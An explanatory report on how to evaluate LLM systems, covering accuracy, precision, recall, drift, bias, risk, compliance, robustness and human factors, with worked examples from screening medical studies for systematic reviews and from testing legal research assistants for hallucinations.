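# What to measure in an LLM system: accuracy, precision, recall, drift, bias, risk, compliance, robustness and human factors

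## What is evaluated and what the nine categories mean

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to take in text and produce text. Most people use one through a product that a company or public body has built around it, such as a support chatbot on a shop's website, a research tool in a law firm, or a program that ranks job applications. Such a product is an LLM system, and whoever releases it has to decide what to test beforehand and what to monitor afterwards.

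The tests fall into nine categories: accuracy, precision, recall, drift, bias, risk, compliance, robustness and human factors. Accuracy, precision and recall are quantities that anyone can compute from a set of graded answers. Most of the other categories compare or weigh such quantities, and human factors concern the user as much as the software.

### The system around the model

JAMN Bot, a mobile app that answers students' questions about policy, has most of the usual parts of an LLM system. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), written by the app's developers, describes how it handles a question. A filter first blocks messages that match patterns typical of misuse, such as attempts to extract sensitive data. The app then searches its own collection of documents for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. If it finds nothing relevant enough, it declines to answer. Otherwise it sends the developers'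 standing instructions, the student's question and the passages together to the model, which writes the reply. The instructions restrict the model to the supplied material.

Developers call those standing instructions the system prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of a large collection of system prompts, reports that they set the assistant's identity, its tools, its output format and when it refuses or refers the user elsewhere. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to look up an order, send an email or run code. The user is also part of the system, because they decide what to ask, what to leave out and what to do with the answer.

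Any of these parts can spoil an answer even if the model's performance has not changed. The search can retrieve an outdated policy. The filter can miss an attack in unfamiliar wording, a weakness that JAMN Bot's developers acknowledge in their pattern check. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to profile models for particular applications, adds that how well a search finds relevant material is not a property of the language model, and that a well-formed citation does not prove that the source supports the answer.

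*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) catalogues fifteen ways in which LLM systems go wrong. In a long conversation, the early instructions can drop out of the text the model can take in. A cost limit can switch requests to a weaker model without any alert. A reply can follow its instructions and still break a business rule. By Vinay's own account, five of the fifteen failures, including invented facts, arise inside the model, so the paper overstates its case when it concludes that these are failures of systems and not of models. The other ten still show why testing the model alone falls short.

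Developers advertise models by their scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring. People disagree about how far a high score misleads buyers. The same model can score differently depending on its harness, or scaffold, which is everything around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another model that scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness gave the model 65 times as much text.

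By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) statistically separated the effects of the model and the harness across many benchmarks. Scores differed by 0.451 between the best and worst models and by 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses, about a fifth as much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also found that no harness was consistently best. The harness made a difference in particular pairings, and which harness did better depended on the model.

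These findings are compatible, because if a harness helps one model and hurts another, its effects partly cancel in an average over many models and benchmarks. A deployer runs one model in one harness on one kind of task, where a gap of ten points is quite possible. The ranking of models can also change with the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agreed across harnesses. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark (with a wide margin of error) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Benchmark scores are therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of models, but the finished system needs its own test. All these figures come from benchmarks for agents, and a chatbot that only answers questions may depend less on its harness and more on the documents it draws on.

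### Agents

An agent is an LLM system that takes several steps and acts through tools. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a system that uses tools, makes successive decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to reach its goal. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union. In a request for information, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) emphasized consequences, describing agents as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions that affect the real world.

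A chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy is an LLM system but not an agent. It becomes an agent when it can also look up the order, verify the customer's identity and send the money back. A mistake in an early step then carries into later ones, and the agent's closing message may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying a flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. A tester of agents therefore needs both the action record, which is the full log of steps and tool calls in a run, and the state of the environment after the run.

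### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation of an agent or plain chatbot has the same basic parts. The test set is the set of inputs given to the system, such as several hundred questions from a shop's customers. Each input usually has a reference answer, which is the correct answer according to experts or records. A grader compares the system's output with the reference answer and gives a verdict. The metric is the rule for turning all the verdicts into a number.

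An LLM system's outputs can be graded by a fixed rule in code, by human experts or by an LLM judge, and the choice affects the result. A fixed rule, such as a check that the reply contains the right date, is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it fails a correct reply in a form that the rule's author did not foresee. Human experts recognize such replies as correct, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, can grade free text at scale, but its grades can vary from run to run and someone has to check them against human grades.

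Testers often combine the three. Anthropic describes a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket, all within ten conversation turns. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the shop's policy.

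A reference answer can be wrong or too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, working separately, should agree on whether an attempt passed. The inputs matter just as much, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to approximate real use in the format of the prompts, the style of interaction and the difficulty of the tasks. A shop that tests its chatbot only on tidy questions from its own staff does not learn how it handles customers' messier ones.

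### Where lists of categories come from

In 2022 most benchmarks reported little besides accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University (2022), scored 30 models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It used 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarizing news, and measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations of scenario and metric.

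HELM evaluated the model, "not a scenario-specific system", so Liang and colleagues gave every model the same kind of simple prompt. They knew that details of prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. This approach was sound for comparing models, but it held constant the prompting that a deployer would design.

The US framework for managing AI risk starts with the system and the setting in which it is used. Its chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics. The most basic is being valid and reliable, without which NIST considers no system trustworthy. The other six are safety, security (with resilience), accountability (with transparency), explainability, privacy, and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in 2025 to remove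 references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the current web version of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

*From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) covers still more of the context in which a model is used. Levinson and Feldman argue that success at single tasks does not show that a model is fit for use, and that the many existing metrics lack a unified structure. They sort the metrics into four domains: performance, interaction with users, operations (cost and speed) and governance (policy and security). They did not test this taxonomy on a deployed system. The nine categories in this report leave out cost and speed, though a deployer will certainly want to know both.

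There is no agreed list of measures, and the same term can mean different things. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also has nine measures, but they mostly concern the stability and range of a model's opinions and replies. Its "drift score" tracks change over the turns of one conversation, while people who run software use "drift" for change over weeks or months. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments, through its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on what testing, evaluation, validation and verification mean.

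### The nine categories

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Precision and recall apply where a system picks items out of a larger set, such as messages that need a human reply. Precision is the share of flagged items that the system flagged correctly. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of items the system should have flagged that it did flag.

Precision has a different meaning in measurement science, where JCGM's *measurement precision*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements. For an LLM system, this property is better called consistency, meaning that repeated runs of the same task give the same result, even if that result is wrong.

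Measuring drift, bias or robustness means comparing one score with another. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or scores after testing. Bias is a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats groups of people. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter. HELM computed both robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered inputs, with typing errors for robustness and changes of dialect for fairness. On a set of questions about stories, the robustness alterations lowered the score of TNLG v2, a large model of the time, from 72.6% to 38.9%.

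Measuring bias starts with calculating the difference in results between groups, but someone must then judge whether the task justifies that difference. NIST also warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

Risk weighs failures by the harm they do. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Compliance is whether a system and its outputs meet the applicable laws, regulations and internal rules, and one breach may be enough to fail. Human factors cover how people understand, use, trust and correct the system, and what they achieve with it, which a set of stored questions cannot measure without people taking part.

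Suppose a shop tests a support chatbot on 1,000 questions and finds 80 wrong answers. The table shows how each of the nine categories applies to this chatbot. All the figures are invented.

| Category | What the shop examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All 1,000 answers | 920 correct, or 92%; error rate 8% |
| Precision | The 60 conversations that the chatbot passed to staff | 40 needed a person: 67% |
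| Recall | The 50 conversations that needed a person | The chatbot passed on 40: 80% |
| Drift | The same questions three months later, after a new returns policy has changed some of the right answers | Error rate 12% |
| Bias | Errors by the customer's first language | 6% on 750 questions from native speakers, 14% on 250 from others |
| Robustness | The same questions with typing errors | Error rate 15% |
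| Risk | What the 80 errors cost customers | 70 cost about $1 each, 10 about $200 each |
| Compliance | Answers that break privacy law or the shop's rules | 4 answers, 3 of them factually correct |
| Human factors | 100 customers who try to solve a problem with the chatbot's help | 70 solve it |

The ten expensive errors account for $2,000 of the $2,070 in harm. A rival chatbot that made 120 one-dollar errors would be less accurate but far less risky. A correct answer can also be unlawful, as when the chatbot gives a customer's address to a stranger. Although 92% of the answers on the test set were right, 30 of the 100 customers leave with their problem unsolved. Some may have left out the date of purchase, which the test questions always included, and others may have misread or disbelieved a correct reply.

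Precision and recall need to be read together. If the chatbot passed all 1,000 conversations to staff, its recall would rise to 100%, but its precision would fall to 5%.

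## Precision and recall in screening medical studies

A systematic review answers a scientific question, such as whether a drug works, by collecting and weighing all the relevant studies. Doctors and regulators act on these reviews, so a missed study can change a treatment. Two or three researchers typically read the titles and abstracts (short summaries) of tens of thousands of papers and then read the promising ones in full, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. A medical review usually takes 10 to 14 months. The first pass through the abstracts, called screening, takes the most time, and several teams have tried giving it to an LLM system.

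One such system is otto-SR. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint that Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues first posted in June 2025, reports a test on 32,357 citations from five completed reviews. The reference answers were the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full papers. Otto-SR's recall, the share of studies belonging in the reviews that it kept, was 96.7%, against 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Medical papers usually report recall together with specificity, the share of irrelevant items that the screener rejects. Specificity was nearly equal, at 97.9% for otto-SR and 98.1% for the researchers.

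The team also reran 12 reviews published by Cochrane, an organization known for its strict methods. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. After people checked the output, a statistically significant result appeared in two reviews and disappeared from one. The rerun also updated the reviews, so some of the additional studies may have been too new for the original reviews to include.

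### The four outcomes

Screening an abstract has four possible outcomes. Suppose a system with roughly otto-SR's recall (97%) and specificity (98%) screens 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. Both counts are invented.

| | Relevant: 200 | Irrelevant: 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| System keeps 390 | True positives (TP): 194 | False positives (FP): 196 |
| System rejects 9,610 | False negatives (FN): 6 | True negatives (TN): 9,604 |

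All the usual metrics come from these four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 97.98% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 49.7% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 97% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 98% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 65.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is low if either of them is low.

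A program that rejects every abstract would find no relevant studies, but it would score 98% for accuracy, slightly more than the system in the table, because it would be right about the 9,800 irrelevant abstracts. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, describe a real case from a published comparison of 18 models. On one review, a small model called gemma:7b rejected all 4,496 papers, including the 172 relevant ones, and scored 96.17%. Another model found 82 of the relevant papers but scored only 91.80%. Accuracy is still popular for this task. Of the 29 papers on LLM screening that Madeyski and colleagues examined, 17 reported it and only seven published all four counts.

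### When relevant items are rare

Half of what the system keeps in the invented example is irrelevant, even though it wrongly keeps only 2% of the irrelevant abstracts. There are simply 49 times as many irrelevant abstracts as relevant ones. If *p* is the share of items that are relevant, then

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With the same recall and specificity, precision would be 98% if half the abstracts were relevant, and about 9% if only 20 of the 10,000 were.

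In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025), Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues measured this effect on 23 Cochrane reviews. They first tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 800 abstracts, about a third of them eligible, and then on all 119,695 records from the reviews' searches, 271 of them eligible. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a recall of 82% both times, but its precision fell from 92.5% to 9.6%, even though its specificity rose slightly.

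Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore does not predict the precision a deployer will get in real use. The deployer can estimate how common relevant items are in real use and use the formula to calculate the expected precision. Even this calculation assumes that the irrelevant items in the test were about as hard to reject as those in real use.

Recall is also harder to measure when eligible studies are rare. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports that Llama 3.1, an older open model, had recall of 90% to 100% when screening abstracts for five reviews. One of those reviews had only 20 eligible studies, so missing one lowered recall by five percentage points.

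### What a recall figure depends on

Otto-SR's lead over human screeners depends a good deal on which screeners it is compared with. Sanghera and colleagues cite earlier research in which one trained screener had a recall of 87%, and two screeners reading every abstract had 97%. Their own three researchers, working alone, had between 72% and 77.5%. In a conference abstract of May 2026, Cao describes otto-SR's human comparison as a "traditional dual human workflow" and the system's performance as "superhuman". But the human workflow's recall of 81.7% is low for two screeners, and otto-SR's 96.7% is about what the earlier research found for a pair. The claim in the preprint's current abstract is only "high performance". Outsiders have had little chance to check these results because the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, according to a librarian's UBC Wiki page, *Otto-SR*.

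Recall also depends on which decisions serve as reference answers. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o found 100% of the studies that the reviewers eventually included. Its recall ranged from 58% to 100% when measured against the abstracts that the same reviewers had kept for a full reading. People keep doubtful abstracts to be safe, so a system that rejects one may not have missed a study that belongs in the review. Final inclusion is the better reference for a review team, though it leaves fewer positives to test on.

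Tests of newer models have produced conflicting results. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) used a Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks, with 93 relevant references among 790. When each prompt contained 100 references, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 100% and a specificity of 95%, and GPT-5 had a recall of 97% and a specificity of 98%. These scores may be too high, because the review was already online in 2024 and the models may have been trained on its conclusions. The researchers also rechecked a reference answer only if all ten runs of a leading model had contradicted it, and the people rechecking could see the models' answers. However, the rechecking changed only five reference answers.

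*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) found much lower recall with newer models. The study tested screening on 1,131 abstracts for a review of the social meaning of gaze, and 316 of them were eligible.

| Screener | Share of abstracts kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42.2% | 82.9% | 59.5% |
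| Team of four assistants | 45.0% | 82.3% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4, files of about 100 abstracts | 43.6% | 82.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4, all abstracts at once | 34.6% | 66.8% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, files of about 100 abstracts | 56.7% | 83.9% | 45.5% |

The people missed about as many studies as the better LLM runs, which suggests that the task was hard. Deciding whether a study treats gaze as meaningful takes judgement, whereas a trial of stem cells is easy to recognize from its abstract. How the team fed the abstracts to GPT-5.4 seems to have mattered more than the choice between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the study was not designed to separate such causes. When the team repeated the GPT-5.4 run that used files, recall was nearly the same, at 82.9%, but 29 eligible studies were selected in only one of the two runs.

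Even these recall figures may be too high. Figalová and colleagues read a paper in full only if at least one of four screeners (two human, two LLM) had kept it. All four rejected 209 abstracts, and nobody knows how many of those studies were eligible. A later LLM run kept 13 of the 209, and a second look found that two of those should have been read in full.

A team can look for missed studies by checking a random sample of the rejects, but the sample has to be large. In the invented example, 6 relevant abstracts lie among 9,610 rejects, and a sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. By a standard statistical rule, a team that finds none in 500 can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the rejects are relevant. That limit allows for about 58 missed studies, which would put recall at 77%. A team that needs a firm figure has to label every abstract in a set as relevant or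 irrelevant before it looks at the system's decisions.

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told The New Republic that reviewers need to validate a tool in the specific review before they use it. This seems right, given how much recall varies from one review to the next. A planned study may provide better evidence. It would assign AI tools at random to 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and compare them with conventional methods, according to slides on the National Academies website.

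### Choosing the cut-off

Developers can make most screening systems stricter or more lenient. If a model rates each abstract's relevance, they can do this by changing the cut-off, which is the lowest rating the system keeps. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a test by Felizardo and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 rated 448 papers for a software-engineering review, 148 of them relevant.

| Ratings kept | Relevant papers found | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
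|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and above | 128 | 20 | 68 | 65% | 86% | 80% |
| 5 and above | 113 | 35 | 27 | 81% | 76% | 86% |

The stricter cut-off produces 41 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more relevant papers. It is the better choice only if a missed paper counts as less than 41/15, or about 2.7, false alarms. Madeyski and colleagues suggest counting a missed study as ten false alarms unless the review team has reason to choose another ratio. At that ratio, the lenient cut-off's errors are equivalent to 268 false alarms (68 + 10 × 20) and the strict one's to 377, so the lenient cut-off is better despite its lower accuracy.

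When a model gives the probability that an abstract is relevant, and a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the system should keep every abstract whose probability is above 1 / (1 + *w*). That cut-off is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 9% when a miss is ten times as bad. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 9 in 100 abstracts rated at 9% are relevant. Anyone using a cut-off should first check that the model's stated confidence is calibrated.

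The wording of the prompt can also act as a cut-off. As Sanghera and colleagues made their prompts favour inclusion more strongly, recall rose and precision fell. With a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, GPT-3.5 missed none of the 271 eligible records but rejected only 42% of the irrelevant ones. Another way to be lenient is to keep every record that at least one of two screeners keeps. In the gaze review, the lead reviewer and the team of assistants each found about 82% of the known eligible studies. Together they found 98%, but they also kept 57% of all abstracts.

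F1 is a poor guide for choosing a screening prompt, because it counts a missed study and a false alarm as equally bad. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* describes a test of 515 prompts with open models on four medical reviews. The prompts with the best F1 had a recall of 72.2%, so a team that picked its prompt by F1 would have missed more than a quarter of the relevant studies.

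In other uses, false alarms are the more expensive errors. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a filter that refuses abusive messages, and 50 of every 10,000 messages are abusive (all figures here are invented). With a recall of 96% and a specificity of 98%, the filter lets 2 abusive messages through and refuses 199 legitimate questions. If each missed abusive message costs the shop $10 in staff time and each wrongly refused customer costs it $5, the errors cost $1,015. Refusing only the clearer cases might lower recall to 80% and raise specificity to 99.8%. The filter would then miss 10 abusive messages and refuse about 20 legitimate questions, for a total of about $200. False refusals also came up in testing at Changi Airport in Singapore. For a filter against requests that could lead to serious injury, missed requests would again be the worse errors.

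### Retrieval and extraction

The same two measures apply to an LLM system's retrieval step, where the number of passages fetched serves as the cut-off. Recall is the share of the needed passages that the search fetched, and precision is the share of the fetched passages that were needed. Suppose answering a question about returning a sale item requires four passages from the shop's policies, and the search fetches ten passages, including three of those four. Recall is 75% and precision is 30%. The missing passage may contain the exception that applies to this customer, so the model can give a wrong answer that is consistent with every passage it received. Surplus passages mostly add expense and processing time, though they can also make the answer worse.

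Losses from successive steps add up. Elicit, which sells an AI research tool, advertises 95% recall for its paper search and 97% for its abstract screening. If both figures hold and the errors are unrelated, about 92% of the relevant studies get through both steps. Otto-SR's 96.7% likewise covers only studies already in the search results.

In fact extraction, recall is the share of the facts in a document that the system extracted correctly, and precision is the share of the extracted facts that are correct. If a review needs 20 facts from a trial report and the system returns 18, of which 17 are right, precision is 94% and recall is 85%. A wrong value lowers both, because the system has reported a false figure and missed the true one. Testers usually leave out specificity, because nobody can count all the facts that a document does not contain. Accuracy makes sense only when the list of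 items is fixed in advance, as in otto-SR's test on 4,495 data points, where the system got 93.1% right and the human researchers 79.7%. Fact extraction at Tookitaki, a company in Singapore, raises the same measurement questions, and free-text output is even harder to grade.

The worse error can differ between two steps of the same review. In screening, a false alarm takes someone a few minutes to check, but reviewers may never discover a missed study. In extraction, a reviewer can see a missing value and fill it in, but a wrong number looks like any other and goes straight into the analysis.

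## Accuracy of written answers from legal research assistants

Written answers are harder to grade than a number extracted from a trial report, which a grader can compare with the number on the page. A lawyer who asks an LLM research assistant whether an employer must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult gets several paragraphs with citations. One sentence may be wrong and the rest right, or the conclusion may be right but the cited case irrelevant. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they can calculate accuracy.

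The best-known errors are invented cases. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions since then that involve AI-fabricated material. Legal publishers sell assistants that search a legal database and then write an answer from what they find. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "100% hallucination-free".

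### The Stanford study

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims with 202 legal questions between March and May 2024, so its results describe products of that time. Of the questions, 80 were general research questions, 70 covered points where the law differs by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as the year of a decision, and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results.

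People with legal expertise graded each answer in two steps, under rules printed in the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*. They first judged correctness. A single false statement, however minor, made an answer incorrect, while an incomplete answer with nothing false in it counted as correct. For correct answers only, they then judged groundedness:

- A grounded answer cites applicable legal sources for its main points.
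- An ungrounded answer leaves a main point without a citation.
- A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support the point.

In the study, an answer counts as accurate if it is correct and grounded, and as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
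| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three products. Many of the products' errors were harder to spot than an invented case. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, and once presented a defendant's statement as the court's view.

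To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written rules and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1, a good result for such a task.

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool. It compared Lexis+ AI, which searches case law and statutes, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides and templates. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that critics said the two tools were not comparable. Thomson Reuters, which owns both Westlaw and Practical Law, replied in *AI on Trial* that it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its own material. The researchers said that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw tool three times. Thomson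 Reuters says it gave them access before publication, but Magesh and colleagues say access came afterwards.

The critics were right about the comparison, but the added test also found problems with the company's Westlaw tool. It gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones. Thomson Reuters put the tool's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests that reflected how customers use it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both companies' and researchers' figures could be true, because the Stanford team deliberately chose hard questions and did not present its error rate as the rate for lawyers' everyday queries. But the 90% figure means little without the questions and grading rules used to produce it.

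### Grading claim by claim

The Stanford team used "grounded" as lawyers do, to mean that the cited source is the law that governs the question. Software developers usually mean only that the source supports what the answer says. By the developers' definition, an answer can be grounded and still be wrong. Lexis+ AI, for example, applied a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and it cited a real, still valid case that describes the old test. An answer can also be correct without being grounded, such as one that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, to show that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage.

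A grader therefore needs to check an answer against both a reference answer and its sources. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the testing company Resaro, describes a way to do this for a travel assistant on the website of Singapore Airlines:

1. An LLM splits the answer and the reference answer into claims, each a single statement of fact. "Travellers need a visa and a passport valid for six months" becomes two claims.
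2. An LLM judge checks whether each claim in the answer matches the reference. The share that do is the answer's precision.
3. The judge checks whether each claim in the reference appears in the answer. The share that do is the answer's recall.
4. The judge checks each claim in the answer against the documents that the system retrieved. This measures groundedness.

Suppose a tenant asks a legal-aid chatbot how to contest an eviction. The reference answer, invented for this example, has four claims: the tenant has 10 days to respond, must do so in writing, must send the response to the court, and can ask the court to waive the fee. The chatbot relies on an old guide.

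| Claim in the chatbot's answer | Matches the reference? | Supported by the guide? |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant has 30 days | No, the limit is now 10 days | Yes |
| The response must be in writing | Yes | Yes |
| It goes to the court | Yes | Yes |
| The court can waive the fee | Yes | No |
| The court's website has a form | The reference does not cover this | Yes |

Precision is 3/5 (60%), recall is 3/4 (75%), and groundedness is 4/5 (80%). The claim about the form lowers precision even though it may be true, so someone should check unmatched claims before counting them as errors. The claim about the deadline is far more harmful, because a tenant who relies on it may lose their home. Yet precision and recall would be the same if the chatbot had given the right deadline and been wrong only about the fee, a mistake that would usually harm the tenant far less.

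Resaro lists weighting claims by importance as future work. A simpler remedy is for experts to mark the critical claims in each reference answer before the test. Any answer that gets one of them wrong then fails, whatever its average score.

The share of wrong claims and the share of answers with a wrong claim can be very different. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight combinations of search method and model on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. On the data protection questions, an average of 1.5% of the claims in each answer from a system using GPT-5 were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. The gap arises because the answers were long, averaging 17.9 claims each. If each claim has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of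 the others, an answer with *k* claims contains an error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*, or about 24% here.

A system using Mixtral, an older open model, had three times the rate of bad claims (4.7%) but nearly the same share of flawed answers (21.5%), because it made only six claims per answer. Length may also have lowered the score of Westlaw's tool in the Stanford test, where one false statement was enough for an answer to fail. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A deployer should report both the rate of bad claims and the share of flawed answers. A lawyer who checks every sentence cares about the rate of bad claims, but the share of flawed answers matters when a member of the public gets legal advice from a city's chatbot and may act on the whole answer.

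### Newer tests and comparisons with lawyers

Vals, a US testing company, collected 200 questions and reference answers from law firms for *VLAIR* (2025). In July 2025 it put the questions to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT, and to lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

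Graders gave up to three points for accuracy (50% of the overall score), three for the quality of the cited sources (40%) and two for clarity (10%). The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. For accuracy alone, the legal products scored between 78% and 81% and ChatGPT 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. The legal products' main advantage over ChatGPT was the quality of their sources, for which they scored six points higher on average.

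A product could get an accuracy score of 80% if 80% of its answers were perfect and the rest scored zero, or if 40% were perfect and the other 60% each lost one of the three points for small errors. The score therefore doesn't show what share of the answers were right. Because of the weighting, an answer with the wrong conclusion could also still earn 50% overall for good sources and clear writing. Comparing these scores with Stanford's would not measure progress, because the Stanford graders gave no partial credit for an answer with a false statement.

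The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer, but they received a score of zero less often than the AI products. The AI products led by an average of 31 points on the questions where they did better, compared with an average lead of 9 points for the lawyers on the questions where the lawyers did better. All the questions were single prompts with no follow-up, and most came with a hint about which jurisdiction's law to search.

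Vals let companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results, and that other key players were missing. At least one tested company is also a Vals customer. The results are good evidence that some AI products can match unaided lawyers on self-contained research questions, but they do not show how products across the market compare.

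In a 2026 study, sixteen law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between AI answers to students' questions about contract law and answers from colleagues (Stanford University, 2026). They preferred the AI answers 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. But the answer a professor prefers is not necessarily correct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) objects that this kind of comparison has no known standard to measure against, and adds that tests of legal AI appear slowly while the products change fast. All the tests described here used models from 2025 or earlier, so current products may well do better.

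### The margin of error

A score on 200 questions would differ a little on another 200 questions of the same kind. For a share *p* of correct answers among *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). If 85% of 200 answers are correct, the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 80% and 90%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

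In the Stanford test, the margin of error was about 7 points for both Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool, far too small to explain the 23-point gap between them. The four-point spread among the AI products in the Vals test could be chance, although it is somewhat more reliable than separate margins suggest because all four products answered the same questions. Results for small groups of questions are even less reliable. Vals found that most participants did much worse on questions about several jurisdictions, but there were only 14 of those.

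The margin of error accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, not for grading mistakes or test questions that differ from those real users ask.

### Checking an LLM judge

Magesh and colleagues rejected LLM judges for legal answers because a grader has to establish whether a source has authority over the question. Later evidence supports some caution. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% but an F1 of 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, its precision was about 41%, so more than half of the errors it reported were not real errors.

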